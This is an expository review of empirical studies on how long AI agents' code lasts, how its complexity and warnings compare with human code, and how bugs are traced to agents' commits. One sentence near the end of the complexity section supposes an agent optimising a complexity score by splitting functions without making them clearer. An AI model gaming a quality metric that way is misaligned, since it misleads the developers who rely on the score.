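The usual method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. A line's lifetime starts when someone merges it into the main version of the code and ends when a later commit first changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unmodified when a study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored, because researchers know only that they lasted at least that long. If a study of the invoice company had ended on day 200, the 18 copied lines would have been censored, because the developer didn't replace them until day 292.

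Censoring makes simple percentages misleading. Suppose a researcher follows ten lines, and developers modify two of them on day 20. Three of the other eight came from a recent pull request, so the data on them end after 50 days. On day 80 developers modify one of the five lines still under observation. Counting the three censored lines as survivors gives a survival rate of 70%, and leaving them out gives 57%. The Kaplan-Meier method instead uses each line only for the period when the researcher could see it. For each time at which developers modified something, let *d* be the number of lines they modified and *n* the number of unmodified lines under observation just before. The estimated share of lines that survive to time *t* is then

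S(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all modification times up to *t*.

In the example, the estimate is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 0.64, or 64%. A plot of the estimate over time descends in steps and is called a Kaplan-Meier curve.

To compare two groups, researchers usually estimate a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which developers modify the lines that are still unmodified at a given moment. In its simplest form, the Cox model for this comparison is

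h(*t*) = h₀(*t*) × exp(β × agent),

where h₀(*t*) is the hazard of human lines *t* days after the merge, and "agent" is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a human one. The hazard ratio is exp(β). If developers modify 1 in 1,000 of the remaining human lines on some day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they modify 0.8 in 1,000 of the remaining agent lines. A ratio below 1 therefore means that agent lines last longer.

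Projects differ widely in how often they rewrite their code. Researchers can account for this by giving each repository its own baseline hazard, h₀(*t*), so that the model compares agent lines only with human lines from the same repository. The model also assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant after the merge. In these studies it often changes, so a single hazard ratio is best read as an average over the observation period.

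### Counting lines or counting pull requests

*Will It Survive?*, by Rahman and colleagues at Concordia University, tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories of the AIDev dataset. Developers had merged the pull requests before August 2025, and the study followed every line until the end of that December, for at least five months. By then, developers had modified 28.0% of the agent-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written ones. The main analysis, which compared lines within the same repository and weighted each pull request equally, found that agent-written lines were modified at a rate about 17% lower than human-written lines (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

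When the team gave each line the same weight instead, the hazard ratio was 0.91 and the interval ran from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference was no longer significant. The two counts can differ widely when one pull request is very large. If 99 pull requests each add 10 lines that nobody touches, and one adds 10,000 lines that someone completely rewrites, developers have modified 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. Counting lines is better for estimating how much code will need rewriting, and counting pull requests is better for judging how a typical contribution fares. The Concordia result supports only the claim that a typical agent pull request lasted longer.

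The advantage also depended on the agent. Rahman and colleagues grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as supervised assistants, which a developer directs and reviews, and treated Devin separately because developers hand it whole tasks. Compared with human code, the hazard ratio was 0.76 for the supervised assistants and 0.95 for Devin, whose code did not differ significantly from human code. Copilot and Codex supplied 980 of the 1,055 supervised pull requests, so the result is weak evidence about Cursor or Claude Code.

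The team suggests that a developer who starts and reviews a task may feel more responsible for the code, but they didn't measure this. Timing is another possible explanation. Half of the supervised pull requests were less than seven weeks old when the dataset closed to new ones, while Devin's were typically from early April. Among pull requests from 16 May 2025 onwards, Devin's lines also outlasted human ones, with a hazard ratio of 0.61, although that comparison included only 133 of its pull requests.

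Agent and human code diverged among lines that survived the first weeks. The hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first 14 days and 0.65 after day 90, so a study of two-week churn would have missed the difference.

### Studies that found no difference, or the opposite

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. At the end, 75.8% of agent lines were unmodified, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but this difference is partly because agent lines were younger on average and had less time to change. When they compared lines within repositories, they found a hazard ratio of 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so they could not tell whether agent lines lasted longer than human lines or not as long.

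Xia and Miller did find that agent lines were more often changed to correct problems. Within 180 days of the merge, bug-fixing commits had modified 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. For all corrective changes, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, the hazard ratio was a statistically significant 1.49. The bug-fix gap is 13 lines per 1,000, which a team could easily overlook in one pull request but not across a large codebase.

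The results also differed sharply between projects, far more than chance would explain. Agent lines fared worse where teams merged a larger share of pull requests without review, with a hazard ratio about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points. But the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

Popescu and colleagues, whose study Rahman and colleagues summarise, checked the lines from each pull request's first commit after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits survived in full slightly more often. The Concordia team's main conclusion was the opposite, but it also found no advantage for agents over roughly the same period, so the two results only partly conflict.

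*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the people's files, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Commit counts measure how often developers return to a file, not how long its lines last, because a commit can leave most of the lines unchanged.

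### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

These studies used different data and different methods, so it is hard to say why they disagree. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab varied the method on the same data, the 215 repositories from their first study. They examined nine choices that every such study has to make. The table pairs each choice with the advice in their checklist for future studies.

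| Choice | Advice | What the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| How to follow a line | Follow the line through moves and renames, not its line number | 36% of modifications found by line number were real, against 99% when following the line itself |
| Which files to keep | Leave out generated and third-party files | Hazard ratio for supervised agents: 0.38 with them, 0.89 without |
| What to count | Report results per line and per pull request | Devin: 0.90 per line, 1.19 per pull request, 1.56 per block of lines |
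| What counts as a modification | Report cosmetic edits separately | Supervised agents within repositories: 0.81 with all edits (not significant), 0.72 without cosmetic ones (significant) |
| How to infer the reason for a change | Use language models, checked against human labels | Only keyword rules found that developers changed Devin's code for different reasons |
| Which code to compare | Compare within repositories | Devin: 0.90 across repositories, 1.06 within them |
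| How to estimate uncertainty | Treat lines from one repository as related | Analyses across repositories in which Devin's code changed sooner: 15 of 22 if lines are independent, 3 of 22 if related |
| How long to watch | Report which pull requests a longer period excludes | Devin: 0.90 with at least five months, 1.70 with at least eight |
| How to identify the maintainer | State whether co-author lines count | Human share of later commits: 87.7% without them, 83.7% with them |

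The checklist also includes checking whether the hazard ratio changes over time and publishing the results of all reasonable combinations of choices instead of one.

The first version of *Will It Survive?* tracked code by line number, which is unreliable. If a developer inserts one line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down by one, and a program that looks for the old text at the old position wrongly counts it as changed. On the same sample of code, this method put the share of modified human-written lines at 64.5%, compared with 29.0% when the researchers tracked the lines themselves.

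The way researchers estimate uncertainty matters because developers often change many lines at once. In a project called lingo.dev, a single commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written to make them pass an automatic check. Treating those lines as independent means counting one developer's decision as 128 pieces of evidence. For Devin's lines across all repositories, a model that assumes independence gives an interval from 0.88 to 0.91, which appears to be strong evidence that they last longer. Allowing for lines from the same repository to change together widens the interval to between 0.43 and 1.89.

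Rahman and colleagues then ran 88 analyses, 44 for the supervised assistants and 44 for Devin, covering the combinations of choices about lines, files, units, modifications and repositories that their data allowed. In every analysis, they treated lines from the same repository as related.

| Verdict | Supervised assistants | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lines last longer | 24 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 19 | 40 |
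| Agent lines change sooner | 1 | 3 |

For the supervised assistants, the hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses, and significant results in agents' favour were more common than when the team shuffled the labels at random. Copilot accounts for most of this pattern. In comparisons within repositories that counted each line once, it was the only one of the four assistants whose interval excluded 1. All 44 analyses reuse the same code, so they show that the result is robust to the choice of method but are not independent confirmations from different projects.

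The direction of Devin's result depends on a single pull request to a project called pdfme, which contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data. Developers modified only 4.8% of that pull request's lines. Without it, Devin's hazard ratio across repositories rises from 0.90 to 1.42, though neither figure is significant. Requiring eight months of follow-up has a similar effect, mainly because it excludes this pull request and others from the same period. Within repositories, none of the 22 analyses found a difference, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code. With so few, the team could expect to detect a difference only if developers modified Devin's lines at less than a third or more than three times the human rate, so Devin's code may well be noticeably worse or better than human code without these data showing it.

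The team also applied the designs of five published studies to its own data. With Popescu and colleagues' approach, 88.6% of Devin's lines and 81.8% of Claude Code's were unmodified after three weeks, compared with 91.7% of human lines. When the researchers compared lines only within the same repository, neither agent's rate differed significantly from the human rate. The gap could therefore partly reflect the projects where people used these agents.

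### Why developers changed the code

A hazard ratio doesn't distinguish bug fixes from new features, so researchers also classify the commits that modify each line. Many use keyword rules, which look for words such as "fix" or "add" in the commit message. These rules can badly misclassify agents' commits. Rahman and colleagues counted security work as preventive maintenance and used "auth", for authentication, as one of its keywords. Their program searched for those letters anywhere in the message, so it also matched the "Co-authored-by" lines in agents' commits. As a result, preventive work appeared to make up 29.7% of changes to agent code and 18.8% of changes to human code. Matching only whole words reduced the figures to 3.9% and 3.5%.

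Keyword rules can also misclassify commits when they match whole words. The lingo.dev commit mostly changed formatting, but the rules class it as a defect repair because its message begins with "fix:". For the reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues labelled 618 commits by hand and compared the labels with those from keyword rules and from three language models. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the rules scored 0.38 and the language models about 0.70, close to the 0.68 between two people. After correcting for the models' errors, the team estimated that about a quarter of the commits that modified code were defect repairs, whether the code came from supervised assistants, Devin or people.

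This casts some doubt on Xia and Miller's finding that agent code needs more correction, but doesn't overturn it. On the Concordia data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when keyword rules labelled the changes and 1.37 when language models did, and neither was significant. The language models' labels were more accurate, and their ratio is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Xia and Miller also used a better classifier than the Concordia team's keyword rules. It combined rules with a language model and agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 100 commits. Agent code probably did need somewhat more repair in the projects they studied, but it is unclear whether that holds more widely.

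### Who maintains agents' code

People make most of the later changes to agents' code, so short-lived lines take more of developers' time than they would if agents maintained their own code. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of later commits to files that agents had created, compared with 93% for files that people had created. In their reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' lines.

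Takerngsaksiri and colleagues appear to contradict this. They found, according to Rahman and colleagues, that 69.6% of the follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests came from the agent that wrote the original. But they counted only confirmed fixes within 30 days, while the other two teams counted every kind of change over a longer period. Devin, for example, made half of its changes to its own lines within 2.8 days of the merge, and many continued the original task. Copilot's changes to its own lines typically came after six weeks. Even so, agents made only about a quarter of all follow-up pull requests to Devin's code in the first month.

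Both studies probably overstate the human share of maintenance. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by their bot accounts. Such accounts made very few of the Claude Code commits in Khosravani and Mockus's census, so Sawada and colleagues probably counted most work done with Claude Code as human maintenance. Xia and Miller also counted co-author lines in commit messages, chose projects where agents were active for months, and followed them into 2026. They found that agents' commits accounted for nearly half of all modifications to agent-written lines. People probably remained responsible for most maintenance in 2025, while agents wrote a growing share of the changes.

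Hidden AI use also affects the human baseline. In the reanalysis, an estimated 5.5% of the 200 pull requests labelled as human that were checked showed signs of AI use that AIDev had missed. This figure is a minimum for hidden AI use in that period.

### What a long life can mean

A line may last because it is correct and well placed. It may also last because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to touch code they don't understand. Sawada and colleagues raise both possibilities to explain why agents' files needed so few commits. The copied date function lasted because the developer who fixed the original didn't know about the copy.

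The available evidence suggests that a line's survival depends heavily on which file it is in. Developers modify test files less often than other code, and 35.6% of the supervised assistants' lines were in test files, compared with 24.1% of human lines. Rahman and colleagues found that the history of the files explained about a quarter of agents' advantage in their main analysis. When they tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change again, a simple model using only a file's size and its number of recent changes did better than models using the code itself. This suggests that files that change often will keep changing, whoever edits them.

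A modification is just as ambiguous. Developers may change a line to repair it, to satisfy a formatting tool, or to extend it because the code is good enough to build on. In Sawada and colleagues' data, 21.8% of commits to agents' files added features and 11.7% fixed bugs, compared with 15.1% and 16.8% for human files. This could mean that the agents' code had fewer bugs, or that agents delivered incomplete features that people had to finish. The classification again relies on an imperfect automatic tool, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

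All these studies cover only code that teams merged, some of it without review, and the Concordia data include only agents from before August 2025. Few of the careful comparisons found that developers replaced agents' code much sooner than human code. This is good evidence that agents' code was not generally disposable, but much weaker evidence that it was good.

Survival would be more informative if researchers also knew how often each line had run and how much the code around it had changed. A line that customers run every day, and that stays the same while developers rework the rest of the file, has had many chances to fail, while a line in a file that nobody has opened since the merge has had almost none. A team that rewards an agent for edits that persist would give both lines the same credit.

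## Complexity and static-analysis warnings after projects adopt AI tools

A line of code can last for years without being good, so several research teams have measured the code itself. A static-analysis tool can score any past version of a repository, which lets researchers compare thousands of projects before and after they adopted an AI tool. Most of these studies look at code complexity and the number of warnings the analysis tool reports.

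### Counting the paths through a function

Suppose the invoice software contains this function, which chooses an email for a customer who owes money:

```python
def choose_email(invoice, today):
    if not invoice.paid:
        if invoice.due < today:
            if invoice.reminders > 2:
                return "final notice"
            return "reminder"
    return None
```

The function has three decision points, one for each `if`, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. The four paths handle a paid invoice, an unpaid invoice that isn't overdue, an overdue invoice with up to two reminders, and an overdue invoice with more than two. A developer needs at least four tests to cover them all.

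Cyclomatic complexity ignores nesting, although conditions inside other conditions are harder to follow. The largest adoption studies therefore use cognitive complexity, a score from the static-analysis tool SonarQube. In this function, each `if` adds one point, plus one more for every `if` around it, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A developer could rewrite the function to handle paid invoices first, then those that aren't overdue, so that no `if` sits inside another. Its behavior and its cyclomatic complexity of 4 would stay the same, but its cognitive complexity would fall to 3.

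The studies add up the complexity score over the whole codebase, so a project that doubles its code by adding equally simple functions doubles its total complexity. The number of warnings also tends to grow with the amount of code.

### Comparing adopters with similar projects

Warnings tend to accumulate in any growing project, so a rise after adoption proves little. Difference-in-differences subtracts the rise in similar projects that didn't adopt the tool. If adopters go from an average of 100 warnings to 150 while similar non-adopters go from 100 to 115, the estimated effect is

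(150 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 35 warnings.

Researchers often work with logarithms, which turn this into a percentage. Adopters ended with 150 warnings when the comparison predicted 115, or 30% more.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, adopters would have changed as much as non-adopters did. This assumption fails if, for example, teams adopt an AI tool just as they begin a large new feature. If that work would have raised their warnings to 130 anyway, the tool added only 20. Researchers can't observe what adopters would have done without the tool, but they can check whether the two groups were already diverging before adoption. Similar trends before adoption make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

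Real projects also adopt tools in different months. He and colleagues handled this in their study of Cursor by fitting a model only to data from projects that had not adopted it, or had not done so yet:

expected outcome = project's usual level + effect of the month + adjustments for size, age and activity.

The estimated effect is the average gap between actual and expected outcomes after adoption.

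### What changed after projects adopted Cursor

He et al. chose comparison projects with the same main programming language as the 806 adopters and similar recent activity, but the match was imperfect. Adopters averaged 496 days old and 1,076 pull requests when they adopted Cursor, while the comparison projects averaged 681 days and 266 pull requests. The two groups' trends before adoption were similar enough to pass the study's statistical checks.

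Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain then faded. Over the whole period after adoption, warnings were 30% higher than expected and complexity was 42% higher. Duplication rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant. Warnings and complexity increased more in projects where the people who had edited Cursor's configuration files made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increases.

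In a sample of projects that adopted AI tools, most of the new warnings were about tidiness. New warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, and those about leftovers such as unused variables rose from 7 to 23. Warnings about likely logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7, and those about outdated functions fell from 18 to 13. This was a convenience sample with no comparison group, so the figures are only a rough guide to the kinds of warnings and don't show what caused them.

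He and colleagues also estimated how complexity, warnings and output affect one another from month to month. They report that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, and that doubling its warnings reduces them by 50.3%. These percentages appear to be miscalculated. The published coefficients, −0.718 and −0.588 on logarithmic scales, correspond to reductions of 39% and 33%, because 2^−0.718 is 0.61 and 2^−0.588 is 0.67.

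Even the full 42% rise in complexity would then cut output by only about 22%. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the model's estimated boost from Cursor. The study therefore supports the claim that technical debt slows later work, but debt can explain only part of why the early gain disappeared.

He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output did remain higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in use across 1,240 open-source projects that had saved their AI chats. Commits containing saved chats made up 32.8% of all commits in the first month after adoption and 4.4% after a year. Some developers may have kept using AI but stopped saving their chats.

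### Separating worse code from more code

The month-to-month model also tests whether Cursor affects warnings and complexity beyond what codebase growth would explain. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects without Cursor. The 9% is not directly comparable with the 42% because this model also adjusts for the previous month's complexity.

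He et al. conclude that Cursor raised warnings mostly by helping projects produce more code. That is plausible, but their main estimate of a 30% rise also adjusted for lines of code, so size alone can't explain why the two models gave different results. The extra complexity is better evidence that the code itself was different. Teams still have more warnings to deal with, whatever the rate per line.

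The choice of statistical method matters even more. In an appendix, He and colleagues tried two other versions of difference-in-differences. With an older method, which can be biased when projects adopt at different times, they estimated increases of 18% for warnings and 26% for complexity. With a newer one, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results, they estimated decreases of 10% and 4%, neither statistically significant.

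He and colleagues suggest that the newer method lacked statistical power because many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects. But its 95% confidence intervals run from about −30% to +14% for warnings and from −23% to +20% for complexity, which exclude the main method's estimates of +30% and +42%. Random noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The main method also adjusts for each project's current size and activity, while the newer one adjusts only for their values before adoption. The estimated increases are thus much less certain than their standard errors suggest.

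Dividing by the amount of code can create a different problem, because a codebase can look healthier just by growing. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agentic AI tools with 77 similar projects. It counted architectural smells, which are signs of poor structure such as two packages that each depend on the other. In the six months after adoption, smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% relative to the comparison group. The number of smells barely changed (+1.1%, not significant), while the code grew by 12.8%, so the lower density was not evidence that AI had repaired the architecture.

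This result is reassuring about established projects in the short term, though the analysis tool failed on many of the largest ones. It is also compatible with the Cursor findings, because a function can become more complex without adding dependencies between packages.

### Autonomous agents and earlier AI use

The Cursor study covers developers working in an AI editor. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used the same main method in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* to study agents that open their own pull requests. They treated the month of a project's first agent pull request as its adoption date and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests. In 401 projects, agents were the first AI tool to leave visible traces. Another 117 had already used an AI editor or assistant such as Cursor or Copilot.

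| Average change after agents arrived | No visible earlier AI tool | Earlier AI editor or assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

The paper's summary gives increases of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity for agents overall, which are averages of the two columns. The evidence on warnings comes almost entirely from projects with no visible earlier AI tool. The estimate for projects with one is nearly identical, at 19%, but much less precise because it is based on 117 projects and only 73 comparison projects.

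In projects that already used AI tools, complexity rose after they adopted agents, although they added no more lines than expected, so faster output doesn't explain the rise. Agents may write more complex code, but the evidence is weaker because complexity was already significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request. It may have been rising for other reasons, or developers may have used agents earlier without leaving a trace. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these early differences as a concern, though they don't see a sustained divergence before adoption.

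The study confirms the Cursor findings on different tools and mostly later adopters. It reports results from only one statistical method, the one that gave the largest quality effects for Cursor, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between methods.

Averages may hide differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these projects according to whether they had committed files of instructions for AI tools, such as coding rules. Among projects with no earlier AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% without the files and by 14% with them.

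It is unclear whether the instruction files caused this difference, and so whether writing a few pages of instructions would help. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that teams that write them may also review code more carefully or use better models. The researchers checked for the files in November 2025, so some teams may have added them only after they began using agents. The gap in complexity is also not statistically significant. If the files made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear nearly one time in five, based on the published standard errors and treating the two estimates as independent.

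### Comparing projects with their own past

When there is no good comparison group, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which projects a trend from before an event and checks whether later data depart from it. With *t* as the number of months since adoption (negative before it), the simplest version is

warnings = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × after + *d* × *t* × after,

where "after" is 0 before adoption and 1 from then on. The value of *c* is the immediate jump and *d* is the change in monthly growth. If a project used to gain 2 warnings a month, jumps by 10 at adoption and then gains 5 a month, *c* is 10 and *d* is 3.

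Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, applied this method to 1,091 open-source Python repositories. Code debt, which usually means problems inside individual pieces of code, grew faster in small and medium projects after generative AI arrived but stayed stable in large ones. In the large projects, architectural debt fell faster than before, while design debt, which usually concerns how classes and modules fit together, increased.

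The stable code debt in large projects suggests that the Cursor results, which come mostly from small projects, may not carry over to bigger ones. However, an interrupted time series without a comparison group cannot separate the effect of the event from that of other changes at about the same time, such as a new version of Python or a change in how the projects check their code.

Modelling the trend is better than comparing averages, which can suggest a decline in quality that the trend does not support. In 608 of the projects that Fang and colleagues studied, the average share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% before the first AI chat to 16.9% after it. But the total number of commits had fallen sharply, and the time series showed no reliable increase in bug fixes, nor any broad change in testing or in how often automated checks failed. Fang and colleagues did not measure static-analysis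 warnings.

### Following each warning to the latest version

Project-level studies can't show whether AI wrote the code that caused a warning. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines individual commits instead. The October 2026 revision covers 302,579 commits with explicit signs of AI involvement, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. It includes five assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) and covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, excluding tests.

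For each commit, the team ran static-analysis tools on the changed files as they were just before and just after the commit. They matched warnings that had the same rule and message at nearly the same line, so that warnings on code that had only moved would not count as new. They attributed an unmatched warning in the later version to the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed. To see whether that warning survived, they found the same file in the latest version of the repository, following any renames, ran the tools again, and looked for a warning from the same rule with similar code around it.

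In librealsense, the software for a line of depth cameras, for example, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined the constant, so the script crashed. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later, and the undefined-name warning disappeared.

Liu and colleagues found that only 9.1% of the commits they studied introduced warnings, 484,366 in total. The share ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. These figures are not adjusted for commit size or the kind of work. Code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as an unused variable, made up 89.3% of the warnings.

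AI commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748), but they added more correctness and security warnings than they removed. The comparison slightly favours AI, because new warnings counted only if they were on changed lines, while removed warnings counted anywhere in the file.

Of the 464,900 warnings that the team could follow, 105,364, or 22.7%, were still present in the latest version.

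| Time since the AI commit | Warnings followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The older groups don't have fewer remaining warnings than the newer ones, although they would if developers removed warnings at a steady rate. Nearly four-fifths of the newest warnings were gone within three months, so perhaps developers clean up soon after a commit or hardly at all. The method could also produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each repository, including work that teams may never have merged, and a warning on an abandoned branch or in a deleted file would count as gone.

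The 22.7% survival rate may also not reflect a typical commit. Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, and their published accuracy figures imply that 48 were still present. The automatic method found 45, so it was roughly right about this sample, but the sample's survival rate was about twice that of the full dataset. One likely reason is that very large commits dominate the full count. Commits that introduced any warnings introduced 17.5 on average, and deleting one huge generated file can remove hundreds of warnings at once. The manual check also found that about 14% of the flagged problems weren't real.

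Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison group because so much AI use is hidden. Their results therefore show that AI-written code introduces lasting warnings, but not that it introduces more of them than human code does. Earlier research found that code smells also persist for a long time in human code.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) applied simple pattern checks to the lines added by agents' pull requests from the AIDev dataset and by human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents also worked. Codex left fewer "to do" notes and overlong lines than people did, Devin left somewhat fewer, and the other agents were similar to people. Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code, with a median maximum depth of four levels compared with three for every other group, and had the most branching per line. Its pull requests were about eight times as large as those of the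 other groups, so it may have been doing harder tasks. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, but the results suggest that a single figure for "AI code" hides large differences between tools.

### Early tools, small projects and scores made for human readers

The data in the Cursor study end in August 2025, and those in the study of autonomous agents end in November 2025. Models have become far more capable since then, and the effects on warnings and complexity were already slightly weaker among later Cursor adopters. Liu and colleagues collected commits up to March 2026, but their data can't show whether AI made the projects worse. The published increases are therefore best read as measurements of tools from 2024 and 2025, and it is not yet known whether current agents still add complexity.

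The projects were also small. Half of those that adopted Cursor had no more than three contributors and 51 stars. Companies often require code review and automated checks that would catch some of these problems before merging. But employees, unlike volunteers, may have to keep using a tool they dislike, so companies could also accumulate more AI-written code.

An experiment could avoid the problem that teams choose when to adopt AI. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to give agents issues that people resolved before 2021, along with the code as it was at the time, and use static analysis to compare the agents' solutions with the human ones. Agents and people would then have done the same tasks in the same projects. So far, they have published only the plan. The models may also have seen some of the human solutions in training.

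He and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about complexity scores, which researchers designed for code that people write and read. Nested conditions raise a function's score because people lose track of them, but an agent may not have the same difficulty. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a higher score predicts harder changes, for people or for agents. An agent that optimised for the score could also lower it by splitting functions into pieces that are no easier to understand. The doubt applies less to warnings about code that can't run. Undefined names, like the missing constant in librealsense, made up 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness warnings that Liu and colleagues found, and they cause a crash when the program reaches them, whether a person or an agent maintains the code.

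## Bugs, reverted changes and production failures

Many static-analysis warnings never lead to a failure, so researchers also count the bugs that developers fixed. To compare AI-written code with human-written code, they need to know which earlier change introduced each bug. Developers sometimes name that change in the commit message for the fix, but researchers usually have to infer it from the project's history.

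### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

The standard method is called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe its three steps:

1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, by matching commits with reports in the project's bug tracker. Some studies instead search commit messages for words such as "fix".
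2. Take the lines that each fix deleted or changed, and use `git blame` to find the commit that last edited each of them.
3. Discard any commit that can't have caused the bug, such as one made after somebody reported it.

The commits that remain are called bug-inducing commits. In the date-parsing example, a developer fixed the October failure on day 292 by replacing the 18 copied lines. SZZ would look up the last commit to edit those lines and correctly identify the agent's commit from day 0. It would not connect the failure with the incomplete fix on day 130, because that commit never touched the copy. For the day 130 fix, SZZ would identify the commit that first added `parse_date` as bug-inducing, although the function did what the company needed while all its clients were American.

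Since October 2013, Linux kernel developers have routinely named the commit that caused a bug when they fix it, which makes it possible to test SZZ on a large scale. Lyu and colleagues ran six versions of SZZ on 76,046 pairs of bug fixes and the commits named as their causes. Precision (the share of blamed commits that really were causes) and recall (the share of real causes that SZZ found) were both between 0.40 and 0.60. On average, recall was 13.8% lower than in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021), which used fixes from many projects.

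SZZ can't trace a bug whose fix only adds code, such as a forgotten check, because there is no deleted line to look up. About 17.5% of the Linux fixes were of this kind. In more than 13% of cases, the cause and the fix had no file in common. For example, one developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to adjust one of those files.

SZZ's first step, identifying bug fixes, introduces its own errors. Earlier work by Herbold and colleagues, summarised by Lyu and colleagues, found that about half of the commits SZZ treats as bug fixes are something else, often because people had filed improvement requests as bugs. SZZ also misses about a fifth of the real fixes.

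If these errors affect AI and human code equally, they make a real difference look smaller. Suppose again that 12% of AI-written changes and 8% of human-written changes contain a defect, with equal numbers of each. If SZZ finds half of the defective changes, and half of the changes it flags have no defect, it will flag about 11% of the AI changes and 9% of the human ones. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, even if every authorship label is right.

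### Reverted commits in 180 million repositories

In their census, Khosravani and Mockus used a variant of SZZ and a simpler measure, which was how often developers reverted, or undid, a commit. Besides using the traces in commits and configuration files, they searched author names for agents, because users of the open-source tool Aider often have "(aider)" after theirs. They then compared three agents' commits with human commits in the same projects.

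| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | −32% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | +34% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | −82% |

The relative differences look large because reverts are rare. Per 1,000 commits, developers reverted about five fewer from Claude Code than from people, and three or four more from OpenHands. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands did worse because people often use it in new projects, where more of the work is experimental. That can only be part of the explanation, because the human commits came from the same projects.

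A revert is fairly good evidence that a team didn't want a change, but most bugs don't lead to a revert. Developers often fix the faulty part in a new commit, and someone working with an agent can ask it to do so. Among Claude Code's commits, 55.4% had messages containing words that suggest a bug fix, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. The agent may have been fixing other people's bugs or its own, and the revert rate doesn't show which.

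### Whether AI commits precede fewer bug fixes

To look for bugs that AI introduced, Khosravani and Mockus took each bug fix made by a person and checked whether AI had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the share of fixes that followed an AI commit by AI's share of all commits in the project. A ratio below 1 means that human fixes followed AI commits less often than AI's share of commits would predict. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. They treat this as evidence against the hypothesis that AI commits systematically introduce more defects.

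The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because a ratio of 1 is the right benchmark only if agents and people are equally likely to work on any file at any time. Suppose an agent and a developer each make 500 commits to the invoice software, the agent only in the upload files and the developer only in the invoice form. The agent introduces 100 bugs and the developer 50, and each fixes their own. Every human fix follows a human commit, so the ratio is 0, although the agent introduced twice as many bugs. Work in real projects is less neatly divided, but the ratio falls whenever people tend to return to files that people edited last. The ratio also leaves out every bug in an agent's code that an agent later fixed.

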